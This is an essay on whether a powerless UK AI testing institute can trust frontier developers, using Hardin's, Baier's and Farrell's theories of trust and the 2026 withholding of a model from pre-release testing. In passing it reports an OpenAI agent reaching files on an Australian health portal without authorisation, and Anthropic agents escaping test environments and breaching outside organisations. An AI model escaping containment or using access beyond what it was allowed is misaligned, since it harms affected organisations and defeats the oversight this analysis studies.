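# Trust between regulators and frontier AI developers when regulators cannot sanction or exit

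## Regulators that can neither punish nor walk away

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the current limit of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments have assigned oversight of these models' safety to very different bodies, from offices that can fine a company to testing institutes that have scientists and computers but no legal powers. Here, "regulator" means any public body that oversees the safety of frontier developers, whatever its powers.

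An institute without legal powers has to rely on AI companies. Reliance means acting on the expectation that someone will do something, whatever their reason. For example, the institute might plan on a developer handing over a model for testing or holding back a system it cannot control. Trust is a narrower kind of reliance, based on how the developer regards one's interests, one's claims on it, or its own promise. Philosophers disagree about which of these matters. Both attitudes look risky for a public body that cannot punish a broken promise and cannot realistically stop dealing with the company that broke it. The British government was in roughly this position in the autumn of 2026.

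### The British institute and Claude Mythos 5.1

The UK set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. AISI describes itself on its website as a government directorate that does research. It has no legal power to compel a company to share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Instead, The Indian Express reported, it relies on voluntary agreements under which developers let it test models before release (pre-deployment access). This went well for some time. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations to have had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

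On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners only. AISI had not tested it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that AISI had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and that comparable American organisations did get access. At about the same time, AISI did test OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release.

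On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

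The timing is a reason for caution about attributing Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 to the White House's request, though some coverage ran the two together. Anthropic withheld the model about three weeks before anyone reported a request, and nobody has published the date on which the White House made it. Mint wrote in *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* that Anthropic "appears to have followed the request", which is an inference from the outcome. Anthropic stated only that the model was available to a set of US organisations and that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access; enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* has the wording. Some Whitehall officials suspected an American request from the start but had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии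 в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian summary of the Financial Times story.

OpenAI's conduct is even harder to interpret. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Neither company would tell Kelly whether it had withheld its new models from AISI. The US official quoted by Politico said prior American review was the policy for "every new frontier model". But AISI got an early look at GPT-6 Astra, so either American reviewers had finished with Astra first or the policy was less uniform than the official suggested.

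This was a request, not an order, though NDTV Profit described it as a US policy that required White House approval. But the companies had reasons to take it seriously. In June the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos-class models, and Anthropic responded by disabling them for everyone, days after their release, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. By July the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). After these events, a developer might well doubt that it could share a model with AISI and stay on good terms with the White House.

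On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that Britain had kept its access. He said in a speech quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* that AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not list the other models, so it is unclear from his announcement whether AISI ever tested Mythos 5.1. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from Politico's report to the first news of the reversal. Counting from the release of Mythos 5.1 gives about six weeks. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1.

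Reporters asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last. He said that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was confident the tests would go ahead.

### Sanction, exit and voice

Here, a sanction means a penalty that the regulator itself can impose on a developer, such as a fine, an order or a ban. A damning test report from AISI might drive away some of a developer's customers, but it isn't a sanction, because the customers decide whether to leave.

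Exit is the regulator's ability to end or reduce its dealings with a developer, at a cost to the developer and a bearable cost to itself. The term comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) asked what people do when a firm or an organisation that they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which is exit, or they can stay and complain, which is voice. Economists had mostly studied the first remedy, since a firm that loses customers notices the fall in revenue. Voice runs from private grumbling to public protest, and its effect is much less certain. Hirschman's interest lay in how the two combine. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could plausibly leave, and where nobody can leave, voice is the only remedy there is. (Loyalty, the third term of his title, keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment and so gives voice time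 to work.)

He also saw that people cannot fully exit some things. Parents who move a child from a poor public school to a private one are no longer the public school's customers, but its quality still affects them because they live in a town whose other children it educates.

A regulator that breaks with a frontier developer is in much the same situation. AISI has trouble meeting either of the two conditions for exit to work as a threat. The developer must lose more from the regulator's departure than it would gain by breaking its word. The regulator must also be able to bear its own loss from leaving, because otherwise the developer will not expect it to leave and has no reason to fear the threat.

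A developer does not need AISI's approval to sell in Britain. Kyle assured industry in 2025 that the testing is "not a barrier to market access" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). If AISI refused to work with a developer, the developer would go on selling to British customers. It would lose a useful credential and some expert scrutiny that costs it little, but it could look for both elsewhere. Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention that AISI faces growing competition from other public bodies and from American non-profits.

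The regulator would lose its early access to the models, which has practical uses. In April 2026 AISI tested the first Mythos model and found it exceptionally capable at cyber offence. Within about a week of Anthropic's announcement, ministers used the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) to warn companies to change how they respond to cyber threats. Without access, ministers would have based that warning on the developer's own account.

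Without developers' cooperation, the AI Security Institute (AISI) could still test open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If AISI stopped working with developers and tested only open models, it would therefore meet each new level of cyber ability roughly half a year late. It could also test closed models after their public release, like any other customer, but this would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which never went on general sale.

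If a regulator walked away, the models would still reach the public it is supposed to protect. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government health portal, as Australian officials disclosed three months later. An Australian testing body could not have prevented this by refusing to talk to OpenAI. A regulator loses less if it withdraws only partially, such as by running fewer joint projects or keeping a more distant relationship, but this also puts little pressure on the company.

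So AISI and its ministers use voice. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) reported that, on the day he announced the restored access, Narayan urged the companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, telephoned or met the heads of the laboratories. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that he "presses" them on the risks and "asks" them to be transparent.

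Voice can succeed. Britain got its access back after weeks of talks with Washington and the companies, including a gathering of developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. But Britain had to direct much of its persuasion at another government, and this kind of success gives AISI no new right to access the next model.

### Who holds which powers

The power to sanction and the power to exit are separate, so a body can have both, only one, or neither. The grid below sorts the main bodies by the powers they hold at the end of 2026.

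| | Can exit at a bearable cost | Cannot exit at a bearable cost |
|---|---|---|
| Can sanction | US federal government as a whole, in part: it controls exports and can choose among several domestic suppliers | EU AI Office, since 2 August 2026; California's attorney general; New York's authorities, from January 2027 |
| Cannot sanction | No frontier regulator; the nearest case is a public office that buys AI services and can change supplier | UK AI Security Institute; US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

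The two testing bodies are in the same cell, but their situations differ a good deal. The American centre sits inside the Department of Commerce and, like AISI, tests models by agreement with the companies. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's. The centre cannot fine anyone, but a developer that turned it away would have to consider the rest of the US government, which can restrict exports and showed in June that it was prepared to do so. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI innovation and security, as a significant shift in the federal approach.

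No comparable body works alongside AISI. Britain has many regulators with authority over particular uses of AI, but no single body coordinates them, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). This follows from a policy of regulating most AI systems at the point of use. Clark (2025) stated that policy in *AI Security Institute*, in reply to a member of parliament who asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers. A model has no point of use before its release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, accordingly lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a legal right to model access and of a power to stop dangerous work.

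The EU's AI Office has the strongest formal powers of the regulators in the grid. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through the office, can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and run its own evaluations. It can require the provider to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. But Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, published before the powers took effect, objected that neither the Act nor its guidance states how far a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. If that is right, the office can punish a company that hides its risk assessment much more easily than one that makes a bad assessment in good faith.

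California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Although these are real sanctions, Just Security notes that neither law lets a regulator halt a deployment or require a particular safeguard.

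The size of the fines also matters. For a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion in Europe and $1 million per violation in California, or 0.002% of turnover. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because California could fine a developer for several violations and a court case brings bad publicity. Even so, the Californian fine alone would not deter a company that expected to gain tens of millions of dollars from releasing a model a month early.

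A large power has the opposite defect, because using it can hurt the government that holds it. The export controls of June 2026 are the best example so far. Within days, 42 security executives and researchers from companies such as Adobe, Zoom and NVIDIA had signed an open letter asking the Commerce Department to lift them. They argued, in iTnews' summary, that the controls took the best tools away from the people who defend computer systems, while Chinese open-weight models only months behind stayed available to attackers. The signatories also named other models with comparable abilities, which many of them regularly use for security audits, so the loss to defenders may have been smaller than they claimed. Still, American users lost the models along with everyone else, and the restrictions proved temporary. A European order to withdraw a widely used model would meet the same objection from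 every hospital and company that relied on it. Developers can foresee this, so a threat that would do the regulator so much harm is weaker than the text of the statute suggests.

This is also why the "can exit" column lists the US government only "in part". It can stop buying from one American developer and turn to another, but it cannot easily do without all of them. Just Security points out that a government that declines to regulate these companies still needs them.

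Legal powers can also fail because a regulator has too few staff to use them. Narayan (2026) notes in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that Parliament's early child labour laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that the inspectorate of 1833 began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. AISI, by contrast, employs over a hundred technical experts but has nothing to enforce.

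### Trusting whom, to do what

British officials describe their position in terms of trust. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee in September that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test a range of important models, and Narayan spoke of a relationship with the United States built on trust. Neither statement specifies what the trusted party is trusted to do. Philosophers commonly treat trust as a three-place relation: A trusts B to do X. One can consistently trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to drive the car.

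The British case depends considerably on what AISI trusts a developer to do. AISI might trust it to hand over a model before release, to answer truthfully about how it trained the model, or to delay the release if the tests go badly. Lending a model to friendly testers for a few weeks demands far less of a developer than cancelling a launch, so a long record of lending models is weak evidence that a company would cancel a launch.

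Sometimes a promise is too vague for anyone to tell whether it has been kept. Developers told the Commons committee that they would not release unsafe models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee also heard that the companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. A developer could therefore keep its promise by its own standard while releasing a model that its rivals would consider unsafe.

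Trusting a developer's competence also differs from trusting its will. Competence is the ability to do something, such as keeping an agent inside its test environment, and will is the readiness to do it even when it is expensive or inconvenient. In 2026 Anthropic admitted that its agents had escaped from test environments and breached outside organisations. Nothing in that admission suggests that the company wanted this to happen, so the failure counts mainly against its competence at containment, while the disclosure counts modestly in favour of its will. A testing institute can learn a fair amount about competence by testing models and safeguards, but it learns about will mainly from what a company does when keeping a promise is against its interests. Such occasions are rare and often ambiguous.

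Mythos 5.1 was one of the ambiguous cases. If Anthropic chose on its own to withhold the model from AISI, the decision is evidence about its willingness to provide early access. If it did so because Washington asked, the decision shows little except that the company would rather disappoint the British government than the American one, as most companies in its place probably would. A developer may be competent and willing to keep a promise but not free to do so. AISI must therefore trust both the company and the government with jurisdiction over it to honor the promise of early access, and it has no power to punish either.

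## Trust as encapsulated interest

Whether AISI can reasonably trust a company that it can neither punish nor leave depends on what makes trust reasonable. The political scientist Russell Hardin argued in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that people trust those who they believe have strong reasons to act in their interests. He thought the main such reason was a wish to keep the relationship going, whether for money, love or friendship. Hardin called this "encapsulated interest" because the trusted person's interests come to include some of the truster's.

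InterPARES Trust, an archival research project, reproduces the definition from the first page of the book. "You value the continuation of our relationship", Hardin writes, and you therefore have interests of your own in taking mine into account. As an argument about a truster A and a trusted party B, it runs:

1. B values the continuation of its relationship with A.
2. The relationship will continue only if B serves A's interests in the matter at hand.
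3. So B has its own reason to serve those interests.
4. So A may reasonably trust B in that matter.

Hardin does not state the second premise in his definition, but his "therefore" depends on it. A tenant's love of her flat gives her a reason to please her landlord only if the landlord could end the lease. The last step also requires B's reason to outweigh whatever B would gain by letting A down. A needs some evidence that it does, and separate evidence that B is competent.

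Hardin's account leaves out some things that people ordinarily call trust. In one of his examples, Kant's neighbours could rely on the philosopher to walk past the window at eight in the morning, but they did not trust him to do it, because he did not take his walk with their interests in mind. The sociologist Karen Cook, in *Trust in Society* (2001), adds that the account covers a B who identifies so closely with A that A's welfare matters to B directly, as a child's does to its mother. It does not cover someone who helps for purely moral reasons, though Cook thinks that many apparent cases of pure altruism fit the account better when examined closely. If a developer lent AISI a model simply because it was the right thing to do, AISI could rely on the developer without trusting it in Hardin's sense.

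Hardin was writing about trust between people, but AISI and Anthropic are organisations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* suggests that most philosophers would accept talk of trusting institutions only if it shares important features with trust between people. Encapsulated interest meets this condition more easily than an account that requires affection, because a company has interests and can plan to protect a relationship. But the people who do this planning change. If a safety team makes a promise to AISI, and then its members leave or a new executive cuts its budget, the company may no longer value the relationship as it did before.

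### The argument without exit

Premise 2 fails when the regulator cannot exit. If AISI will keep dealing with a developer whether or not the developer serves AISI's interests, then on this account the developer has no reason to keep its word, even if it values the relationship highly. Premise 1 fails when the regulator has nothing the developer wants, because the developer would not mind if the relationship ended.

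The strength of the developer's reason depends on both premises at once. Suppose, purely for illustration, that dealing with a testing institute is worth £20 million a year to a developer, and that breaking a promise would raise the chance of losing this from 5% to 55%. The breach then costs the developer an expected £10 million a year. If the institute can hardly afford to leave, and the chance rises only from 5% to 6%, the same breach costs £200,000. An institute in the second position that made itself twice as useful would raise the cost to £400,000, which is still very little beside the revenue from a new model. (A fuller calculation would also ask how much the developer cares about later years.)

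The argument works much better in the opposite direction. AISI values its access to models, and a developer can end that access. AISI therefore has its own reason to consider the developer's interests, and the developer may reasonably trust AISI to guard its secrets or to warn it before publishing a bad result. Much of this is harmless, since a testing body ought to keep secrets, but it is more worrying when the developer would benefit from a mild report. This incentive is not evidence that AISI has ever softened a finding. Still, AISI's director writes of "trusted relationships", and on Hardin's account the companies have better grounds for trusting AISI than AISI has for trusting them.

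### A gun, a marriage and a bond without law

Hardin tested his account on cases where one person can be nearly certain of another's behaviour. Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, uses one of these cases against the philosopher Lawrence Becker, who had argued that trust of Hardin's kind is ultimately indistinguishable from knowledge and power. A gunman holding someone at gunpoint has power over his victim and knows that the victim has an overwhelming interest in obeying. But nobody would say that the gunman trusts the victim, because he is so certain of the victim's interests that trust is irrelevant. The victim obeys to survive and does not want the relationship to last.

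A regulator with overwhelming powers of punishment would not need to trust developers, just as a gunman does not need to trust the person he threatens. No regulator of frontier AI developers is in that position. Even the EU's AI Office has to find a breach before it can punish one, so it still has to judge what a company will do when nobody is looking.

Hardin's comparison of marriage laws shows how exit affects trust. Where the law makes divorce very difficult, a husband can be confident that his wife will stay, but his confidence is in the law. He has to trust her if divorce is easy, because she can leave and will stay only if she values the marriage. The possibility of exit therefore makes trust necessary, but it also helps make trust reasonable, because it gives each spouse a reason to treat the other well.

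AISI's position is closer to that of a spouse who cannot leave and whom no law protects than to either version of the marriage above. Suppose a wife has no income, no relatives to take her in, and no court that would hear her complaint. Her husband does not have to treat her well to keep her. If he is kind, she will be fine, but her grounds for expecting good treatment then lie in his character. Premise 2 is false of her marriage, and the law gives her no other reason for confidence.

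In their introduction to *Whom Can We Trust?* (2009), Cook, Levi and Hardin mention research on immigrants who are exploited by people from their own country, often the very people on whom new arrivals depend. Some newcomers misjudge whom they are dealing with, some calculate that the likely gain is worth the risk, and others have no choice, given conditions at home. An observer who saw only that they all went to work for the same employer might conclude that they all trusted him. But for those who had no choice, relying on him doesn't show whether he deserves trust. Similarly, AISI's continued dealings with a developer after a disappointment don't show whether the developer deserves trust.

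Unlike the trapped wife, who cannot rewrite the marriage law, AISI belongs to a state whose parliament could give it legal powers. British law would have limited reach over a model that an American company built and kept in America, but it could at least set conditions for selling the model in Britain.

### Why power makes promises hard to believe

Exit and power are both matters of degree. The political scientist Henry Farrell, who developed his view partly in conversation with Hardin and fellow political scientist Margaret Levi, argues that trust becomes harder to justify as the gap in power widens. In *Trust and interests* (2007), he argues that without external sanctions, powerful people mostly have little interest in being trustworthy towards weaker ones. He allows that some may be noble enough to behave well anyway, but he would not want to count on it.

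*Absolute power can be a terrible weakness* (Farrell, 2025), an essay about would-be autocrats, shows the mechanism most clearly. As a ruler grows more powerful, he can make promises and threats more freely, because fewer people can punish him for going back on them. For the same reason, people have less cause to believe him. A ruler with absolute power has no incentive to keep his word to anyone. Everyone can work this out, so nobody has reason to trust him, even when he sincerely means to keep a particular promise. Farrell's examples are Columbia University and the law firms that made concessions to the Trump administration and then found that it expected more. Others who saw this had less reason to make concessions themselves.

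A developer's assurances to AISI have the same weakness to a lesser degree. No developer has absolute power, as Anthropic's response to the American export controls in June 2026 showed. But Farrell's argument depends on how much AISI could penalise a developer for breaking a promise, and it could do very little. AISI therefore has reason to discount a developer's assurances more heavily than a large customer with a choice of suppliers would. The argument also applies between governments, since Britain has few ways of penalising the American government for changing its mind about access.

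One part of Farrell's argument does not apply to AISI, and this makes AISI's position worse. Absolute power weakens his rulers because other people can stay away. He draws on research about "tying the king's hands", which holds that independent parties would sooner flee a monarch who refuses to be bound than cooperate with him. A king who wants their cooperation therefore has a motive to accept limits on his power. AISI cannot flee, so a developer that refuses to bind itself still gets AISI's cooperation and lacks that motive.

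The evidence on how trust responds to power comes mostly from other settings. Farrell and Knight (2003), in *Trust, Institutions and Institutional Evolution*, studied industrial districts, areas where many small firms cooperate closely in production. They suggest that shifts in power among the parties first change patterns of production, which then affects trust and cooperation. Firms in such a district can partly choose their partners, while AISI mostly cannot, so the finding supports a general link between power and trust more than it supports any estimate for a testing institute.

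*Power Decreases Trust in Social Exchange* (Cook 2015) reports experiments that varied how far each participant depended on a partner, and the more dependent participants trusted more. This result is awkward for Hardin and Farrell's reasoning, which implies that the weaker party should be wary because a stronger partner with alternatives places little value on this particular relationship. According to the researchers' account in *Time*, there were four experiments. Weaker negotiators perceived their partners as more trustworthy than stronger negotiators did, and in an investment game the weaker players handed over more money. The paper favours an explanation based on motivated cognition, in which people who depend on someone want that person to be trustworthy, and come to believe and act accordingly.

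These results do not refute Hardin or Farrell, whose claims are about when trust is reasonable, not when people feel it. But if dependence itself produces trust, an institute's sense that it has good relationships with developers is poor evidence that they will keep their promises, especially where the institute depends on them most. However, the participants were individuals in laboratory games, and a government department that has lawyers and is watched by a parliamentary committee may well be less prone to wishful thinking.

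AISI also need not believe what its public language suggests. *As if trust* (MacKenzie and Moore, 2024) describes a man who lacks sufficient grounds to trust some people to finish a job in two weeks, but acts as if he trusted them. Officials who speak warmly of a developer may be doing the same, which would be sensible if they also planned for the developer not doing what they were relying on it to do.

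### What AISI can offer

AISI does have things that developers want. Its technical staff can find dangerous flaws before an attacker does. Because it is part of a government with intelligence agencies, it can pass on classified information about threats, which a private tester would not have. A developer that can say it submitted a model to AISI also gains some credibility with customers. These benefits support premise 1, but they would support premise 2 only if AISI were willing to withhold them from a developer that broke its word.

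AISI would probably not withhold threat information from a developer. Suppose British intelligence learned that a hostile state was about to steal the trained parameters of a developer's best model. AISI would want to warn the developer at once, even if the developer had broken a promise the day before, because the theft would endanger Britain too. So although the information is valuable to the developer, it gives AISI almost no leverage over the developer's conduct.

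Expertise and credibility are different because the developer gets them through the testing itself. If it does not hand over a model, AISI cannot find the model's flaws and the developer cannot advertise the test, so the developer loses both benefits without anyone at AISI deciding to punish it. Something close to premise 2 therefore holds automatically for the promise of early access, which may help explain why developers kept lending their models for so long when no law required it.

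A promise to delay a release if the tests go badly has no such support. By the time the promise matters, the developer already has AISI's findings. AISI could refuse to test the next model, but it would then lose access to that model. Hardin's account therefore gives AISI some grounds to trust a developer to hand over models, but much weaker grounds to trust it to delay a release. Even the stronger grounds have limits, since Anthropic's reasons for withholding Mythos 5.1 from AISI, whatever they were, outweighed the benefits of testing.

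A defender of Hardin could also revise premise 2. Even parties who cannot separate may get on well or badly, and B may care which. AISI could answer a developer's questions slowly, assign fewer people to its models or write about them less tactfully. A developer that valued good relations would have a reason to avoid provoking this. The revision seems right, since most long relationships involve many small favours that either side can withdraw. But it probably gives AISI only slight leverage, because slower and thinner testing also leaves AISI knowing less about the model.

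Another reply is that the developer need not care about AISI in particular. B may encapsulate the interests of someone else who wants the same thing as A. For example, neither a bank nor AISI wants a model that leaks the bank's data, so a developer that wants to keep the bank as a customer has a reason to do what AISI would have asked for. Such outside audiences may well do more than AISI can to constrain developers.

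On Hardin's account, however, this puts AISI in the position of Kant's neighbours. It can rely on the developer's conduct, but the developer is not acting with AISI's interests in mind. Kant owed his neighbours no explanation if his habits stopped being convenient for them. Similarly, a developer could please both the American and British governments only as long as American officials did not object to British testers, and it could stop pleasing the British government without thinking any worse of AISI.

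### Reliable or trustworthy

Some philosophers think Hardin's account describes the wrong thing even where all its premises hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female employees well only because he believes he would face legal sanctions if he did not. The women can rely on him because his behaviour is predictable, but few people would call him trustworthy.

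The original example is not a counterexample to Hardin's account, because the employer does not want to keep his relationships with the women and would gladly dismiss them if he could. The encyclopedia entry therefore changes the case so that he does want them to stay, but mainly to daydream about having sex with them. He therefore has to treat them well enough that they do not leave. Hardin's account appears to count him as trustworthy, because he serves the women's interests in order to continue a relationship he values. The entry argues that he surely is not trustworthy if the women have an interest in being treated well in more than a superficial way.

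The example depends on a distinction between disappointment and betrayal. An alarm clock that fails to ring disappoints its owner but does not betray him. Several philosophers hold that trust, unlike reliance, leaves a person open to betrayal. The employees who know that their employer acts only from fear of the law could be disappointed in him, but he could not betray them. On this view, if a British official felt betrayed over Mythos 5.1 rather than just inconvenienced, the official must have expected something of Anthropic beyond a calculation of its own advantage, perhaps goodwill or a sense of being bound by its commitments.

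Hardin requires less for trustworthiness than his critics do. According to the encyclopedia, he thinks the central problem of trustworthiness is whether, and in what circumstances, one can expect a continuing commitment from someone. The source of the commitment matters much less. This position suits a public body rather well. AISI wants dangerous models to stay off the market. It does not need a developer to be fond of it, and it would have trouble finding out whether the developer was, but it can study the developer's interests more easily.

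But motives also matter to someone who cares only about reliable behaviour. The second employer serves the women's interests only as far as it must to keep them at their desks. A developer that values AISI's testing mainly as a credential has a reason to deliver the model on time and be polite to the testers, but no such reason to mention a weakness that AISI has not thought to look for. AISI can see that the developer is punctual and polite, but it may never learn about the omission.

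Hardin's defenders can answer that he always tied trust to a particular matter. If AISI trusts a developer to disclose weaknesses, a developer that hides them is not serving AISI's interests in that matter, so the account does not count it as trustworthy. The employer might similarly be trustworthy about pay but not about respect. This answer successfully defends the definition, but in practice AISI would still have to judge how a developer behaves in matters it cannot see, using evidence drawn mostly from those it can observe.

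Farrell, who builds on Hardin's idea of encapsulated interest, raises a related worry in *The Political Economy of Trust* (2009). He warns that if institutional incentives explain everything a person does, it is hard to talk meaningfully about trust. He thinks trust involves more than the mechanical incentives in formal models. His cases include makers of packaging machinery in northern Italy, who cooperate closely, and members of the Sicilian Mafia, who can never be sure that a friend is not luring them somewhere quiet to strangle them. On this view, trust is possible only where people have some discretion about how to behave and others have some basis for predicting how they will use it. The developers AISI deals with have plenty of discretion, but AISI lacks a basis for predicting how they will use it.

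### Cooperation without trust

Hardin did not think that a lack of trust should always be solved by creating more of it. Cook, Hardin and Levi, in *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005), argue that people can cooperate to mutual benefit without trusting each other, and that a society with little trust can still function well. Business partners can trade without trust because the state enforces their contracts. An employer can give an employee great responsibility without trusting her if he monitors her work. In a small community, people may keep their agreements because they care about their reputations.

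Distrust can even help, on their account, because it gives people a motive to build such arrangements. The framers of the American constitution distrusted government, so they devised checks and balances to hold it to account. Hardin, in *Distrust* (2004), argues that nuclear deterrence during the Cold War was a kind of institutionalised distrust that kept relations between the United States and the Soviet Union stable for four decades. In the same volume, Levi, Matthew Moe and Theresa Buckley study the National Labor Relations Board, an American agency that deals with disputes between unions and employers. The board could not overcome the two sides' distrust of each other, so it tried to equalise their power in negotiations.

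The thesis persuasively describes how strangers do business, but it is less reassuring for AISI, because most of these substitutes for trust need a power that AISI lacks. Someone has to set up the institutions that replace trust and give them some force. Contracts need a court. An employer who monitors his staff can enter the building and dismiss them, whereas AISI sees only what a developer agrees to show it. The Soviet Union and the United States could each retaliate by destroying the other.

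That somebody need not always be a state. Cook, Levi and Hardin cite the economic historian Avner Greif's work on the Maghrebi traders, medieval merchants who dealt with one another over long distances. The traders wrote their own rules because the trade was profitable, and a merchant who cheated was likely to lose friends and status as well as income. Their shared written language helped news of a betrayal spread. Testing institutes in different countries might try something similar by agreeing that if a developer shut out one of them, the rest would stop cooperating with it. The American testers' access to Mythos 5.1 suggests that such an agreement is far off.

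Cook, Levi and Hardin regard government as the main source of such institutions in large and complex societies. Legal powers might, however, damage AISI's existing relationships. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more one party monitors and constrains another, at least past a certain point, the less it can be said to trust the other. James Walker and Elinor Ostrom, in their chapter of *Whom Can We Trust?*, likewise find that government attempts to create incentives sometimes hinder trust and cooperation. But they study the management of commonly held resources, such as fisheries and forests, whose users may already have habits of reciprocity that a badly designed rule can damage.

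The editors themselves expect a reliable and neutral state to have the opposite effect in many cases. When the law insures people against the worst outcomes, they can start with small risks and learn about each other. A legal right to see a model before its release would give AISI this kind of insurance. Its relationship with developers might be less warm and informal than under a voluntary arrangement, but developers would know that AISI could insist on access, and AISI would no longer have to treat each loan of a model as a favour it must be careful not to lose.

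## Trust that rests on goodwill, promises or being trusted

AISI has little reason to expect a developer to delay a release out of self-interest after bad test results. A developer might still delay because it cared about the people at risk, because it had promised to, or because it did not want to fail someone who was counting on it. Philosophers have built an account of trust on each of these motives. If any of these accounts applies to companies, AISI could reasonably trust a developer even where Hardin's encapsulated interest is absent.

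### Goodwill

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), argued that to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill towards you, not only on their habits or fears. A person who trusts accepts that the other could do harm and expects that they won't. Baier used this to explain why misplaced trust can end in betrayal, while mere reliance can end only in disappointment.

Her example of a shopkeeper comes closest to AISI's position. Suppose someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, so they still rely on the shop even though they no longer trust it. They can rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him guard against poisoners. They may also trust him to want his customers unharmed, "at least as long as" this doesn't conflict with his profits. His goodwill is genuine, but customers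 might be wrong to count on it if a recall would be expensive.

Many people at frontier developers probably wish the public well in the shopkeeper's sense. But their goodwill would have to outweigh a great deal of revenue to delay a launch.

Baier thinks trust is rational when the truster has no reason to suspect that the other person has strong motives that conflict with what they are trusted to do. Trust can be rational despite such a suspicion if the truster is confident that other motives will outweigh the conflicting ones. A developer about to launch a profitable model has a conflicting motive, so AISI would need this confidence. In Baier's example, a husband who has begun to doubt how his wife is raising their children gets this confidence from his power over her, since she would face hardship and lose the children if she failed him. If he concluded that only fear kept her to her duties,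 he would give her almost no discretion. AISI has no comparable power over a developer and cannot limit its discretion in this way, because the developer decides for itself what to release.

People with goodwill can also be untrustworthy if they take on more than they were entrusted with. Baier treats trust as a kind of entrusting, in which A leaves something valuable in B's care and lets B decide, within limits, how to look after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly she meant it, because nobody left the decoration to her. Similarly, a developer might hide a dangerous flaw from AISI because it believed the public would be safer if fewer people knew. It would be acting out of goodwill towards the public, but making a decision that AISI had not left to it.

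The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects critics' arguments that goodwill is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. People trust strangers to behave decently without supposing that the strangers feel anything for them, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. The philosopher Karen Jones therefore added the condition that the trusted person must also respond favourably to the thought that someone is counting on her. Some philosophers stretch "goodwill" to cover conscientiousness, but Jones later worried that this makes the word mean little more than having some positive motive. The objection about strangers matters more to AISI, because a developer could delay a dangerous release purely out of duty.

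### Commitment

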